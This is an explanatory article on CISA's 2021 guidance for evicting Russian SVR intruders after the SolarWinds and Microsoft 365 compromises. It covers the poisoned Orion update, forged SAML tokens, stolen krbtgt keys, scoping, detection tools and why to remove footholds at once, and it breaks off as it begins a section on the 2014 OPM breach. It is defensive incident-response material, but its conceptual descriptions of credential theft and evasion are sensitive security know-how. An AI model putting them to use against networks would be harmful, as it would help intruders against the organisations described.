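# CISA's 2021 eviction guidance after the SolarWinds and Microsoft 365 intrusions

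## The 2020 intrusions and the order to evict

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) is a twelve-page procedure for removing Russian intelligence hackers from a computer network. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps defend the networks of federal civilian agencies and can issue binding orders to those agencies. It published the procedure as AR21-134A on May 14, 2021, five months after news broke that hackers had entered federal networks through a widely used software product. The US government later identified the hackers as officers of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. "Eviction" means removing an intruder along with every foothold, which is any means of coming back, such as malware, a stolen password, a forged login or a changed setting.

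The guidance is short because CISA listed what agencies had to do and mostly referred readers to documents from Microsoft, the National Security Agency and the security company FireEye for how to do it. Once inside, the hackers mainly compromised the systems that control who may log in, and the steps make little sense without knowing this.

### A poisoned update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor and configure the machines on a network. Orion needs access to nearly everything it monitors, so administrators commonly gave it broad privileges, which made the Orion server a valuable target for spies.

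According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, a May 2021 post, the intruder used a tool called SUNSPOT to insert malicious code, called SUNBURST, into Orion while an automated system was turning its source code into a finished product. The company's stored source code stayed clean. The intruder rehearsed the insertion in October 2019. SolarWinds then signed the infected builds with its own certificate and shipped them to customers as ordinary updates between March and June 2020. The intruder had been inside the company for at least nine months before the rehearsal, and SolarWinds never established how the break-in began.

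Once a customer installed the update, SUNBURST looked up an address under avsvmcloud[.]com, a domain the intruder controlled (the brackets prevent accidental clicks). For most victims, nothing further happened. For a few that the intruder selected, the reply contained a second domain or address, and the infected server connected to it to receive commands. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector Organizations*, an alert that CISA issued in December 2020 and kept updating, therefore warned readers not to treat contact with the first domain as proof of a break-in. CISA later based its orders on whether further activity had followed that first contact.

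It also explains why the victim counts differ so much. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version, and press reports often gave that figure as the number of victims. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 were actually hacked through SUNBURST. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on servers with no internet connection. A sample of lookup records suggested that very few of the rest had any contact with the intruder's command server. This is a statistical estimate from a company with an obvious interest in a low number, but government figures were close to it. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security advisor for cyber, counted nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies, and warned that investigators might find more.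 The small difference may be because SolarWinds included only customers hacked through SUNBURST, and the intruder had other ways in.

Agencies that had never used Orion could not assume they were safe. CISA's investigators found victims that did not use Orion, and others that ran it but showed no sign that anyone had exploited it. In some cases the intruder had guessed passwords, tried common passwords against many accounts, or used poorly secured administrator logins on remote-access services. The security firm Volexity saw what it believed was the same group use a previously stolen secret key to get past the second login check on a webmail server. MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, also lists break-ins through the accounts of companies that resell cloud services.

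FireEye uncovered the campaign after detecting an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. By December 15, Microsoft and other companies had redirected avsvmcloud[.]com to an address on a Microsoft blocklist. This disabled SUNBURST wherever it was still waiting for instructions, but did not help networks where the intruder had already opened a second channel. The US government attributed the campaign to the SVR on April 15, 2021. By then, security companies had given the hackers several names, including UNC2452, Nobelium and Dark Halo. The SVR group's older name is APT29.

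### From the internal network to Microsoft's cloud

Most large organizations run their internal Windows networks on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and logins. Servers called domain controllers store its records, which include an entry for every person, every computer, and every service account, the type of account that programs use. Orion had its own service accounts, often with high privileges.

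When an employee logs in, an Active Directory domain controller checks the password and issues a ticket that proves the login took place. The controller protects this ticket with the key of an account called krbtgt. When the employee later opens a shared folder, the computer presents the ticket and receives a second one that is valid only for the server holding that folder, so the employee doesn't have to enter the password again.

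Anyone who steals the krbtgt key can forge login tickets in any name, and the domain controllers will accept them. Changing the employee's password does not help, because the forger does not need it. MITRE ATT&CK lists two relevant techniques from the campaign. The intruder used privileged accounts to copy directory data from domain controllers, which can expose the krbtgt key and everyone's password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords). The intruder also requested tickets for service accounts and took them away to crack the accounts' passwords offline, a technique called kerberoasting.

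By 2020 many of these organizations kept their email and documents in Microsoft 365, a cloud service with its own separate directory, then called Azure AD. To spare staff a second password, they often set up federation, in which the cloud service accepts logins that the organization's own identity server vouches for. A federated login runs like this:

1. An employee opens webmail, and Microsoft sends the browser to the organization's identity server.
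2. That server checks the employee against Active Directory and, if the rules require it, asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone.
3. It then writes a short statement of who has logged in and when, called a SAML token, and signs it with a private key.
4. Microsoft checks the signature and lets the employee in.

In this arrangement, Microsoft trusts the signature on a token instead of checking the password itself. An intruder with administrator control of the internal network could steal the signing key, write a token for any employee, and include the claim that the second check had succeeded. CISA called such tokens "unauthorized but valid", and their validity made them hard to spot. In its alert, CISA told defenders to look for small oddities: a token good for 24 hours when most organizations allow one hour, a token used at the exact moment of its creation, or a token with no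 matching login on the identity server.

Two other methods worked inside the cloud account. In one, the intruder changed the federation settings at some victims so that Microsoft would also accept tokens signed with the intruder's own certificate. Logins could then take place entirely outside the victim's equipment, and the victim might never see them. The other method used service principals, the identities under which applications act in a Microsoft cloud account. A backup program, for example, might have one with permission to read every mailbox. The intruder attached an extra certificate to an existing service principal and could then do whatever that application could do, without logging in as a person. CISA found that this left little evidence in the records.

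Even if an agency unplugged Orion, deleted the malware and reset every employee's password, the stolen signing key and the added certificate would still work. Neuberger had this in mind when she called identity the part of a network that is "the hardest to clean up". CISA concluded in its alert that if the intruder had administrator credentials or had forged tokens, fixing individual machines and accounts would probably fail, and the organization should treat its whole system of identity and trust as compromised.

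### Five months of orders

CISA issued its first order about the intrusions, Emergency Directive 21-01 (*ED 21-01*), on December 13, 2020, the day the campaign became public. It was the agency's fifth emergency directive, according to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise* page. Federal law requires civilian agencies to comply with such directives, but they do not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

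CISA told agencies to disconnect or power down Orion immediately, and to confirm by noon the next day that they had. Agencies with the skills to copy the server's memory and disks had to do that first, to preserve evidence. There was no patch to install, and CISA knew of no other remedy. Once an agency had removed all the intruder's accounts and footholds it could identify, the directive also required it to treat every machine Orion had monitored, which could be every machine on the network, as compromised and rebuild it from trusted sources.

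CISA narrowed its directive as it learned more. The original covered all Orion releases from 2019.4 to 2020.2.1 HF1 ("HF" means hotfix, a small update). A first supplement on December 18 cut the list to the few releases that contained the malicious code. A second, on December 30, gave agencies still running clean releases one day to upgrade. The third, on January 6, 2021, replaced the blanket rebuild with requirements that depended on what had happened on each network. It also required every agency that had run an infected release to do forensic analysis, and set two reporting dates later that month.

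None of this was a plan for removing the intruder. The January supplement told the worst-hit agencies to keep their Orion servers disconnected, leave them unchanged, and wait for further instructions. In March CISA published *Guidance on Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), a notice announcing two new resources on the intruder's later move from internal networks into federated logins and Microsoft 365.

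CISA issued the order to evict on April 22 as Supplemental Direction v4. It sent the order to agencies without publishing it and promised to deliver the detailed instructions directly to those that needed them. On May 14 it made the order public and released the instructions as the guidance. The order is binding and sets out who must act and by when, while the guidance contains the steps. CISA only encouraged organizations outside the federal government to follow them. In *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, Eric Goldstein, who ran CISA's cybersecurity division, urged any organization that the campaign might have affected to commit the resources the steps required. He described the purpose only as reducing the likelihood that the intruder would keep a foothold. CISA later closed the directive along with nine others, as Smith reported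 in *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives* (2026).

### Who had to do what

CISA applied its rules to individual networks, and an agency might have several. It treated all machines that shared a trust relationship or any login credentials with Orion as one network, regardless of their location or physical connections. An office across the country that accepted the same administrator password as the Orion server belonged to the same network, because an intruder who controlled the server could log in there too.

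Each network then fell into one of three categories. The directive contains short definitions, and CISA's alert has fuller ones:

- Category 1 networks never had the malicious code. Most of them had simply never used an infected release of Orion.
- Category 2 networks had the malicious code, but forensic work showed that it did nothing, or at most contacted avsvmcloud[.]com. There was no second channel and no other sign of the intruder.
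- Category 3 networks used an infected release and have evidence that the intruder went further. The typical evidence is contact with avsvmcloud[.]com followed by traffic to a separate domain or address.

The alert also places a network in Category 3 if its contact with avsvmcloud[.]com stopped suddenly before December 14, 2020, and its defenders had done nothing to stop it. CISA did not explain why, but presumably the intruder had ended the contact, perhaps after switching to a channel that was harder to detect.

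To qualify for Category 2, an agency had to show that nothing further had happened, using the server's memory and disks as well as network and cloud records. An agency that could not do forensic work or search for known traces of the intruder had to assume a breach and ask CISA for help finding someone who could.

The April order applied only to Category 3 networks, including those that contractors ran for an agency. Its rule has two parts:

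1. An agency with a Category 3 network had to complete the pre-eviction phase for that network.
2. If the pre-eviction work turned up evidence of additional intruder activity, the agency also had to complete the eviction and post-eviction phases.

An agency that completed the first phase and found nothing more could stop there. The deadline was noon Eastern time on July 16, 2021, 85 days after the order and nine weeks after the public release. An agency that discovered follow-on activity later had 90 days from the discovery.

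Agencies could depart from individual steps but had to document and justify each deviation. Those unable to finish on time had to send CISA a detailed plan with a completion date for the remaining work. The department-level chief information officer, or an equivalent official, had to submit a report attesting to the agency's status. In June several agencies still had work outstanding, according to a GAO passage quoted by House Oversight Democrats (2022).

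The second part of the rule fits awkwardly with the rest of the guidance. CISA wrote that every step was necessary to fully evict the intruder from a Category 3 network, yet the order let some Category 3 agencies stop after the first phase. The exemption is sensible in that the later phases are disruptive, and the evidence that put a network in Category 3 might be a single exchange with a second domain that led to no further activity. But the exemption depends on what an agency finds, and this intruder worked hard to avoid detection. An agency with thin records could qualify only because those records didn't show what the intruder had done.

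CISA partly covered that risk inside the pre-eviction phase. A Category 3 agency that cannot confirm that all its credential activity is harmless must assume that the intruder holds the most powerful administrator credentials on its Orion server. CISA did not make clear whether that assumption counts as "evidence of additional adversarial activities", the phrase in the order that triggers the other two phases. A cautious agency would conclude that it does. An agency that wanted to avoid the shutdown could argue that it doesn't, but would still have to report its status to CISA.

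### The rule applied to three invented agencies

Suppose a small grants office ran Orion 2019.4 HF4, one hotfix before an infected release. On December 13 it had to disconnect Orion, because the original directive covered the whole range of versions. Five days later, CISA cleared its version in the first supplement. The office is in Category 1, so it can run Orion again if it upgrades, blocks the server's access to the public internet and meets CISA's other security conditions. The April order imposes no requirements on it, but CISA would still advise it to look for signs of the intruder, since Orion was only one of the ways in.

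A mapping agency installed 2020.2 HF1, which carried SUNBURST, in July 2020. Its Orion server contacted avsvmcloud[.]com for five months, until staff took it offline on December 13. The sudden stop does not count against the agency, because its own staff caused it. Stored network records show that no reply pointed to a second domain, and the server's memory, its disks and the agency's cloud logs show no other sign of compromise, so the agency falls into Category 2. It tells CISA how it reached that conclusion, changes every credential the Orion server had used, and rebuilds the server from scratch. The April order does not apply to this agency either.

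The third agency, which pays out benefits, installed the same release. Its records show a reply in late July 2020 that named a second domain, then traffic to that domain. In August all contact with avsvmcloud[.]com stopped, though nobody at the agency had touched the server. The agency is in Category 3 and must complete pre-eviction by July 16, 2021. During that work, an analyst finds a certificate attached to a service principal in Microsoft 365, and no administrator can explain it. That is additional intruder activity, so the agency must now complete all three phases by the same date or send CISA a plan for the rest.

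If the analyst had found nothing, the agency could have reported its results and stopped. If someone had then found a forged token from 2020 on September 10, 2021, the agency would have had until December 9 to complete the applicable phases.

### The three phases

The guidance has 24 steps. The first six, before eviction, take place while the network is still running. The affected agency maps which systems trust one another, investigates suspicious accounts and tokens, searches for traces of the intruder, tightens its firewalls, and examines the link between its internal network and Microsoft's cloud. The eleven eviction steps begin with disconnecting the network from the internet, which CISA estimates will last three to five days. Staff then reset the krbtgt account twice, remove the malware they have found, rebuild altered machines, and replace passwords and keys across the whole organization.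 They also separate the cloud accounts from the internal network and clean them, restart every server and workstation, and check that each task is complete. In the seven steps after eviction, the agency reports the remaining risk to its leaders, who decide whether to reconnect. It then spends 60 days putting stricter controls on administrator accounts, reports to CISA, and keeps watching for the intruder's return. Throughout, staff must discuss the work on channels outside the compromised network, because the intruder had been targeting incident responders' email accounts.

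## Scoping: finding what the intruder holds

Scoping means finding out which systems, accounts and credentials an intruder has reached. It takes up most of the first five pre-eviction steps. Staff do this work on a live network while the intruder may still be inside, and CISA's guidance delays the main removal until scoping is complete. An agency starts with logins, working out which systems could have been compromised together and which passwords and keys the intruder could have taken. It searches its machines for malware later.

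### The trust boundary

In step 1, an agency identifies its trust boundary, the set of systems that accept the same logins or trust one another. Active Directory divides an organization into domains, each with its own domain controllers, and groups domains into forests. Domains in the same forest trust one another automatically. Administrators can also set up trust between forests, for instance after two offices merge. CISA told agencies to list these relationships and decide which systems fell inside the boundary.

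The boundary usually extends beyond Active Directory. Many organizations use an identity provider, a service that verifies a user's identity once and then confirms it to other systems. CISA's examples are Okta, Duo and Microsoft's federation server. An agency has to list every provider it uses and every system that accepts logins from those providers.

Suppose the benefits agency described earlier runs Orion in its main forest. A regional office has a separate forest that trusts the main one, and a cloud payroll service accepts logins from the main forest through Okta. Both are inside the boundary. A laboratory network with its own accounts and no trust relationships is outside, unless someone there uses a password that the Orion server also held, because CISA's definition covers any shared credential.

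For this step, the agency needs good knowledge of its own network but no evidence about the intruder. A forgotten trust relationship could do more harm than a missed piece of malware, because staff would leave the systems behind it out of every later step, including the password resets.

### Following the credentials

Step 2 starts at the Orion server. Staff look for suspicious activity by accounts connected with it, especially service accounts that Orion used. They also list and investigate every credential the server stored or used, including Windows accounts and the logins for routers and switches.

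CISA suggests a "transitive mapping" from these credentials to the systems they accessed. An intruder who takes a credential can use every machine it opens, and may find more credentials there. Suppose the benefits agency's Orion server holds the password of a backup account:

1. The backup account has administrator rights on 12 servers, because it copies their files every night.
2. On one of the 12, a domain administrator logged in to fix a fault and left the session open. Windows keeps material from that login in memory, and anyone with administrator rights on the server may be able to copy it.
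3. With that material, the intruder can act as the domain administrator and log in to a domain controller.
4. The domain controller stores the krbtgt key and the password hashes of every account in the domain, so the agency has to count the whole domain as lost.

The map shows how far someone who controlled the Orion server could have gotten, but nobody has shown that the intruder took any of these steps. The second step is realistic, though. *Early Bird Catches the Wormhole*, the security company CrowdStrike's account of its investigations into the same hackers, describes them using Mimikatz, a tool that extracts credentials from a computer's memory.

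Staff can use a note in the eviction phase to extend the map past the first set of systems, a step CISA does not explain. According to the note, agencies should treat credentials seen on a compromised machine as at risk, and any system later accessed from those accounts as compromised. Staff can therefore list the credentials seen on each compromised machine, then the systems those accounts later accessed, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. Where administrators use one powerful account everywhere, that may take only two or three rounds.

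The size of the map also depends on what counts as access. CISA refers to systems that the credentials "accessed", which an agency learns from login records. If the records showed the backup account on only five of its 12 servers, the agency could safely drop the other seven only if the records went back to the day it installed the infected update and the intruder had not tampered with them. An agency with shorter records would do better to map everything the account had permission to open.

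Under CISA's first rule for handling uncertainty, a Category 3 agency must assume when scoping that the intruder has the Orion server's strongest administrator credentials, unless the agency can confirm that all its credential activity is harmless.

Showing that an account is uncompromised is hard because the intruder may have had access for months. Staff would need records of the account's logins throughout that time and someone who knew what the account normally did. Even good records may not be enough. CISA warned that when an intruder holds many of a network's credentials, the activity will often look like standard use because it goes through the network's own services and accounts.

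How much an agency must treat as compromised under this rule depends on how it set up Orion. If the strongest credential on the server was a backup account with rights on a dozen machines, staff still have to work out how far the intruder could have gone from there. If Orion ran with domain administrator rights, as some customers allowed, staff have to treat the whole domain as compromised from the start.

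### Forged logins

In step 3, staff look for forged SAML tokens by searching for tokens with no matching login on the identity server. CISA's *SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), a table of the intruder's known techniques and how to detect each one, lists event numbers they can use. For a genuine federated login, a domain controller records event 4769 when it issues a service ticket, and the federation server records events 1200 and 1202 when it issues the token and checks the user. Cloud logins without these entries are suspect.

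Before October 31, 2020, Microsoft's cloud audit log included a code, 16457, that could indicate a forged login, though guest accounts sometimes produced it too. The code disappeared from the log about six weeks before the campaign became public. For later logins, CISA could recommend only behavioral signs, such as a service account behaving unusually or a user connecting through several VPN services.

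One such sign is "impossible travel", in which the same user logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. Employees who use VPNs set off false alarms. CISA also noted in the same row of the table that the intruder got around this check by using IP addresses that were mostly in the victim's own country.

CISA's second rule, in a note to this step, repeats the warning from its alert that the entire trust boundary counts as compromised after an organization loses administrator credentials or discovers forged logins. Recovery then requires "a full reconstitution of identity and trust services", which means rebuilding the systems that issue and check logins. CISA added that, against an intruder this capable, rebuilding the whole environment is in many cases the safest action. It expected many organizations to need outside help.

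Together, the two rules can lead an agency to treat its whole network as compromised without finding any trace of the intruder. If poor records prevent the agency from ruling out credential theft, it assumes that the intruder has the most powerful credentials on the Orion server. If those are administrator credentials, the second rule treats everything inside the boundary as compromised too. CISA did not say that an assumed compromise triggers the second rule as a confirmed one does, but its instruction to "proceed as if" the credentials are compromised is hard to read any other way.

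An agency in that position still has reason to keep searching, partly because new passwords do not remove malware or reverse a changed setting on a router. A full rebuild would make much of the search unnecessary, but CISA did not require one. Its eviction steps let agencies keep some machines on which the intruder read data but apparently altered nothing, and staff have to examine the machines to identify which ones qualify.

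### Searching for known techniques

In step 4, staff search for traces of the intruder, using CISA's table as their list. The table groups dozens of techniques under MITRE ATT&CK headings and describes what the intruder did and what a defender might look for in each case. For example, the intruder renamed AdFind, a tool for listing the contents of Active Directory, to look like an ordinary Windows program. CISA therefore told defenders to look for programs running with AdFind's distinctive instructions, whatever their file names.

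CISA advised agencies to start where one source of data would expose several techniques. Once an agency knew which techniques its existing tools could detect or stop, it could make "risk-based decisions" about the rest, so it could complete the step with some known techniques unchecked. CISA also acknowledged that the table might omit techniques that responders had not identified.

Some entries also show how little an investigator could recover afterwards:

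- The intruder edited legitimate scheduled tasks to run its own tools, then put the tasks back as they were. A later audit of the tasks would find nothing wrong.
- It started programs on other machines through Windows Management Instrumentation, a standard administration feature. Defenders have to catch this as it happens.
- For the infected Orion code, which carried a genuine SolarWinds signature, the detection advice is "N/A".

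Many of the other searches depend on records of the exact commands someone typed, which Windows does not keep by default. An organization that turned on this logging in 2021 could watch for new commands but could not search earlier ones.

To automate some of the work, CISA released CHIRP, a free scanner described in its *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity Using the CHIRP IOC Detection Tool* (2021). CHIRP examines a computer's event logs and registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings) and compares files with patterns from known malware. It looks for two of the intruder's programs, TEARDROP and Raindrop, and for signs of credential theft and movement between machines. A scan takes one to two hours and changes nothing on the computer.

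CISA recommended running its CHIRP tool on Orion servers and on any machine the intruder might have reached from them, so an agency needed some idea of the intrusion's extent before it could choose where to scan. CHIRP gave each indicator a confidence score, but staff had to confirm the results. For every confirmed hit, CISA advised making a forensic copy of the system and analyzing it. A second tool, Sparrow, looked for related signs in Microsoft's cloud.

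CHIRP scanned only Windows. CrowdStrike later found that the intruder had installed a Linux version of GoldMax, one of its backdoors, in mid-2019. The file was named to blend in with the machine it was on, and it restarted whenever the machine rebooted. An agency could have had clean CHIRP results on every Windows computer while that backdoor ran on a Linux server.

### Why known signs were not enough

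Searching for known signs works well against intruders who reuse the same files and addresses. An investigator finds one malicious file, notes its name, digital fingerprint and the address it contacts, and searches every other machine for the same details. According to Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021), the SolarWinds intruder worked hard to defeat this method.

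The malware loaded Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that real attackers also use to control machines. Microsoft found that the intruder had prepared a different version of the malware for each computer, with its own file name, folder and settings. No two of the Cobalt Strike instances it examined used the same command domain. The passwords on archives of stolen files also varied. Microsoft had rarely seen other hackers make such an effort, and concluded that the intruder wanted to keep victims from identifying every compromised machine and from usefully sharing what they had found.

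The intruder also hid the connection between Orion and the malware that followed. SUNBURST, running inside Orion, placed a script and a Cobalt Strike loader on the disk, then changed a registry setting so that the script would run the next time Windows launched a routine program called dllhost.exe. The script started the loader and deleted the registry change. Because SUNBURST did not start the loader directly, an investigator who checked which program had launched which would see no link to Orion. Microsoft thought the intruder wanted to protect the valuable Orion backdoor in case someone discovered Cobalt Strike.

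Other habits left gaps in the evidence. The intruder switched off detailed event logging before periods of intensive work and switched it on again afterwards, so an investigator could find a log that looked normal before and after the activity that mattered. The intruder also disabled security software on a machine before moving to it, changed the dates on files, and probably deleted some of its programs after use.

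Microsoft saw the handover from Orion to Cobalt Strike in only a small number of cases, and it relied on data from a security product that it sells and recommends in the same article. But it published detailed technical evidence, and CISA's table describes many of the same methods, citing Microsoft and other security companies.

The disguises were also imperfect, since many of the loaders contained function names beginning with "Tk", which Microsoft suggested as a clue for defenders. Such patterns can expose malware that a search for exact file names would miss. But someone has to collect several samples to notice a pattern, and a single agency might have only one.

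The intruder often needed no malware, which was a second problem for defenders. CrowdStrike describes "credential hopping," in which the intruder used a different account for each move through a network. In its example, the intruder logs in to an internet-facing server with a stolen local account, then uses a service account to open a remote desktop session on an internal server. From there it reaches a second server as a domain administrator, then enters Microsoft 365 as a user with high privileges in the cloud. Each account appears in only one part of the route, so an analyst who reviews accounts one at a time might notice nothing.

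In some cases the intruder connected to an employee's computer with that employee's account. If the employee had locked the screen without signing out, the intruder took over the open session. The resulting record looks like the employee logging in to their usual machine. At every victim where CrowdStrike investigated the intruder's cloud logins, all Microsoft 365 users had to pass a second login check. The intruder bypassed the check by stealing browser cookies from users who had already passed it.

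CrowdStrike often found the intruder by asking why a login had come from a particular machine. Most of its investigations began with suspicious activity in Microsoft 365, which it traced back to servers inside the victim's network. An employee has little reason to read email from a domain controller, so a login from one deserves attention even if the account and password are valid.

At several victims, the intruder kept using the same set of accounts, which was its main weakness. Newer versions of Windows Server have a little-known database called User Access Logging, which records who used a server's services and from which address, and keeps those records for up to three years. In one investigation, CrowdStrike found that an account the intruder had recently abused had also logged in from an unexpected address two years earlier. That address led investigators to another compromised machine,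 and they eventually found systems still running malware from that earlier period.

That case supports CISA's decision to put credentials before malware. The intruder could prepare a new program for each machine more easily than it could acquire a new identity for each login, so accounts linked parts of the intrusion that files did not. The case also shows how incomplete a search based only on the 2020 malware could be, because CrowdStrike needed records of the old logins to find the old machines. It had those records only because Windows saved them by default.

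### Network devices and missing records

The rest of step 4 deals with network equipment and record-keeping. Agencies had to audit all settings for routers, switches and other network devices that the Orion server stored or managed. CISA wanted them to check both the settings in use and any that a device could load at startup. An intruder could alter only the startup settings, which would take effect at the next reboot. CISA recommended rebooting these devices during eviction if possible, so an agency that skipped the check might activate the intruder's change itself.

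Agencies also had to review their telemetry (records of activity on computers, networks and cloud accounts) and set their tools for endpoints, such as laptops and servers, to "aggressive collection". CISA told them to begin with their most valuable systems and accounts. The extra data helps staff see what the intruder does next, but it cannot replace records from 2020 that an agency never made or had already deleted.

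GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review of the federal response, found that differences in how well agencies preserved data had limited evidence collection. House Oversight Democrats quoted a passage from the review in which officials described significant gaps in agencies' log data.

Even an agency with 180 days of logs, the minimum that CrowdStrike recommends keeping for internal wikis, would have had too few for this campaign. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* says the intruder was active since at least March 2020, and Microsoft estimated that hands-on work inside victims' networks began as early as May. An agency that saved its last 180 days of logs when the campaign became public, on December 13, 2020, would have had nothing from before mid-June, and so might have missed the intruder's first weeks. One that waited for the guidance to come out in May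 2021 would have had nothing from before mid-November 2020.

This makes the first assume-compromise rule necessary. An agency with no cloud logs for the summer of 2020 could not show that its cloud credentials were safe then, however skilled its analysts. Staff who found nothing in such incomplete records might mistake this for evidence that the credentials were safe.

Progress since then has been slow. In a later review, GAO reported that agencies still named technical problems with event logging as one of three main obstacles to preparing for cyber incidents, along with staff shortages and limits on sharing threat information. In June 2025, GAO found that CISA had not finished key work to support endpoint detection and track agencies' cloud assets. As of May 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation on cloud assets as open.

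### Hardening the network

In step 5, agencies make the network harder to move through while they prepare for the eviction. They start with the firewalls at its edge, where CISA told them to remove any rule that allows traffic without a clear, documented need and to block all other traffic by default. They should also reduce the number of machines that can reach the internet directly. Domain controllers should never be able to browse the web, but a Microsoft analysis cited by CISA found that privileged users often opened Internet Explorer on them.

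Agencies then restrict traffic inside the network. CISA recommended firewalls on individual machines, especially to limit connections between workstations, which rarely need to communicate directly. It also told agencies to close or monitor the ports for services such as Remote Desktop and SSH. CrowdStrike's credential-hopping example depends on both services. Even with the right password, the intruder would need another route if the internet-facing server could not open a remote desktop session on an internal machine.

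These barriers are weaker against someone who already has administrator rights. The intruder had previously changed Windows firewall rules on victims' machines to reduce the traffic from its own searches, then removed the changes. With similar access, it could reopen a connection that the agency had just blocked. CISA asked for tools that detect connections as well as filter them, which gives staff a chance of noticing a reopened connection.

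Two other measures limit what machines can run and what they can contact. Agencies should let only approved programs run (allowlisting), especially on systems that provide remote access. CISA advised doing this carefully, presumably because an incomplete list would also block legitimate work. Every internal machine should also look up internet addresses only through the agency's own servers. SUNBURST had used such lookups to make its first contact with the intruder. Sending them all through one place gives the agency one record to search and one place to block them.

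The last preparation is to keep every computer that needs updating switched on for as long as possible during the eviction. Changes to Active Directory have to reach all of them before the network reconnects, and staff have to confirm that each has restarted. In 2021, with many employees working from home, a laptop could be off or disconnected for days. CISA suggested "jailing" such machines when they next connected, confining them to a small, separate part of the network until staff had verified their updates.

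## Why remove everything in one operation

CISA had agencies map the intrusion first, then carry out the eviction steps as one operation with the network cut off from the internet. During scoping, analysts will usually find something that staff could remove at once, such as a malicious program on one server or a certificate nobody recognizes, but under this approach they leave it in place until the eviction. Whether that is wise depends on how an intruder responds to losing only some of its footholds, and on how much it can steal while the defenders are still looking.

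### The case for waiting

One surviving foothold can be enough to restore the others. Suppose the benefits agency finds malware on five servers and deletes it on a Monday, but misses a backdoor on a sixth and puts off replacing the stolen krbtgt key. On Tuesday the intruder connects through the sixth server, forges an administrator's login ticket and puts new malware on the first five. Changing passwords before removing the malware might also fail. If a program on an administrator's computer records keystrokes, the intruder gets the new password as soon as the administrator types it. That risk probably explains why CISA told agencies to follow the listed order as well as complete every eviction step.

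Partial removal also alerts the intruder. An intruder might blame a routine reboot if one backdoor stops responding, but will probably realize they have been discovered if three stop in a week on unrelated machines. NSA, CISA, FBI and others' *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from 13 countries, warns that a partial response may alert hackers to an investigation and put a full eviction at risk.

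A warned intruder can plant more footholds, switch to tools the defenders have not seen, or go quiet until the investigation ends. There is some evidence that the SVR's hackers adapt like this. Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020), an account of three break-ins at one US think tank, describes an intruder that used malware mostly for single tasks, as a fallback when it had lost other ways in. In July 2020 Volexity also noticed unusual headers in the web responses from the intruder's command servers, which exposed several more of its servers. The intruder later fixed this, and Volexity thought it had probably realized that the headers made its servers identifiable.

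If intruders behave like this, defenders should learn the extent of the intrusion quietly and then remove everything together. After a partial cleanup, an intruder that holds the keys to the login system is almost certain to restore its access. A partial cleanup could also warn the intruder, but that depends on whether it is paying attention. At the think tank, the intruder worked mainly in weekly operations to collect email. An intruder that checks in every Friday may not notice a cleanup that runs from Monday to Wednesday.

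### What waiting costs

The intruder keeps stealing while the defenders map the intrusion. If a group collects email every week, six weeks of quiet investigation could allow six more collections. NSA and its partners expect an established compromise by the Chinese hackers to include repeated, large-scale theft. The intruder may also reach more valuable systems during the investigation, making the map out of date. An agency that keeps 90 days of logs also loses the oldest day of logs for each day it waits, unless someone saves copies.

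Staff can limit some of this harm without revealing much, for example by taking a sensitive database offline and calling it maintenance. But if the intruder is about to copy an agency's most valuable records or destroy its systems, stopping the intruder matters more than keeping the investigation secret. Until then, the agency has to weigh what another week of searching is likely to find against what the intruder is likely to take, usually with poor estimates of both.

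### Two rough models

The numbers in these two models are invented, and the models are only meant to show how the argument works.

Suppose an intruder has 20 footholds, and the defenders have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so they will probably miss at least one. To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.5 percent chance of finding each one.

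Now suppose that 15 of the footholds are stolen passwords and keys, and the agency replaces every credential of those kinds, including ones it has no reason to suspect. If the replacement is complete, the defenders have to find only the other five footholds, and their chance of success rises to 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent, even though they are no better at searching. CISA paired its demand for thorough scoping with resets across the whole organization because the resets make most of the searching unnecessary.

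Real footholds are not independent. If the intruder had put the same program on 20 machines, a search would find either all the copies or none, so the chance of complete success would be nearer 95 percent. The SolarWinds intruder varied its malware from machine to machine, which moves the chance back toward the lower figure. The resets can also fail together if the agency has left a trusted forest out of its trust boundary.

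The other model compares how fast defenders remove footholds with how fast the intruder replaces them. The intruder starts with 20 footholds. Defenders remove four a day, and the intruder, once warned, replants three a day. If both work at a steady pace, the total falls by one a day, so the defenders need 20 days to clear the network instead of five, and they remove 80 footholds in total. If the intruder replants only overnight, the defenders finish on day 17, when they remove the last four before it can respond. If the intruder replants four a day, it never loses access.

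Disconnecting the network from the internet is meant to stop the intruder almost entirely from replanting what staff remove. CISA's eviction has eleven steps and takes several days, but an intruder who cannot reach the network cannot respond between steps. Malware already inside could still act on instructions it received earlier. Microsoft 365 also stays reachable from anywhere, so an intruder with access there could keep working until staff reached the cloud steps.

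Working faster can partly make up for losing surprise. If the defenders could remove eight footholds a day, they would finish in four days even if the intruder replanted three a day. The model is optimistic, though, because it assumes that new footholds are as easy to find as the old ones. An intruder who knows what the defenders found will probably hide the next set better.

### The Office of Personnel Management, 2014

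The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) once carried out an eviction of this kind and missed an intruder. At the time, OPM held the background investigation files of people who had applied for security clearances. The fullest account is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee. Krebs on Security (2016) set out the timeline.

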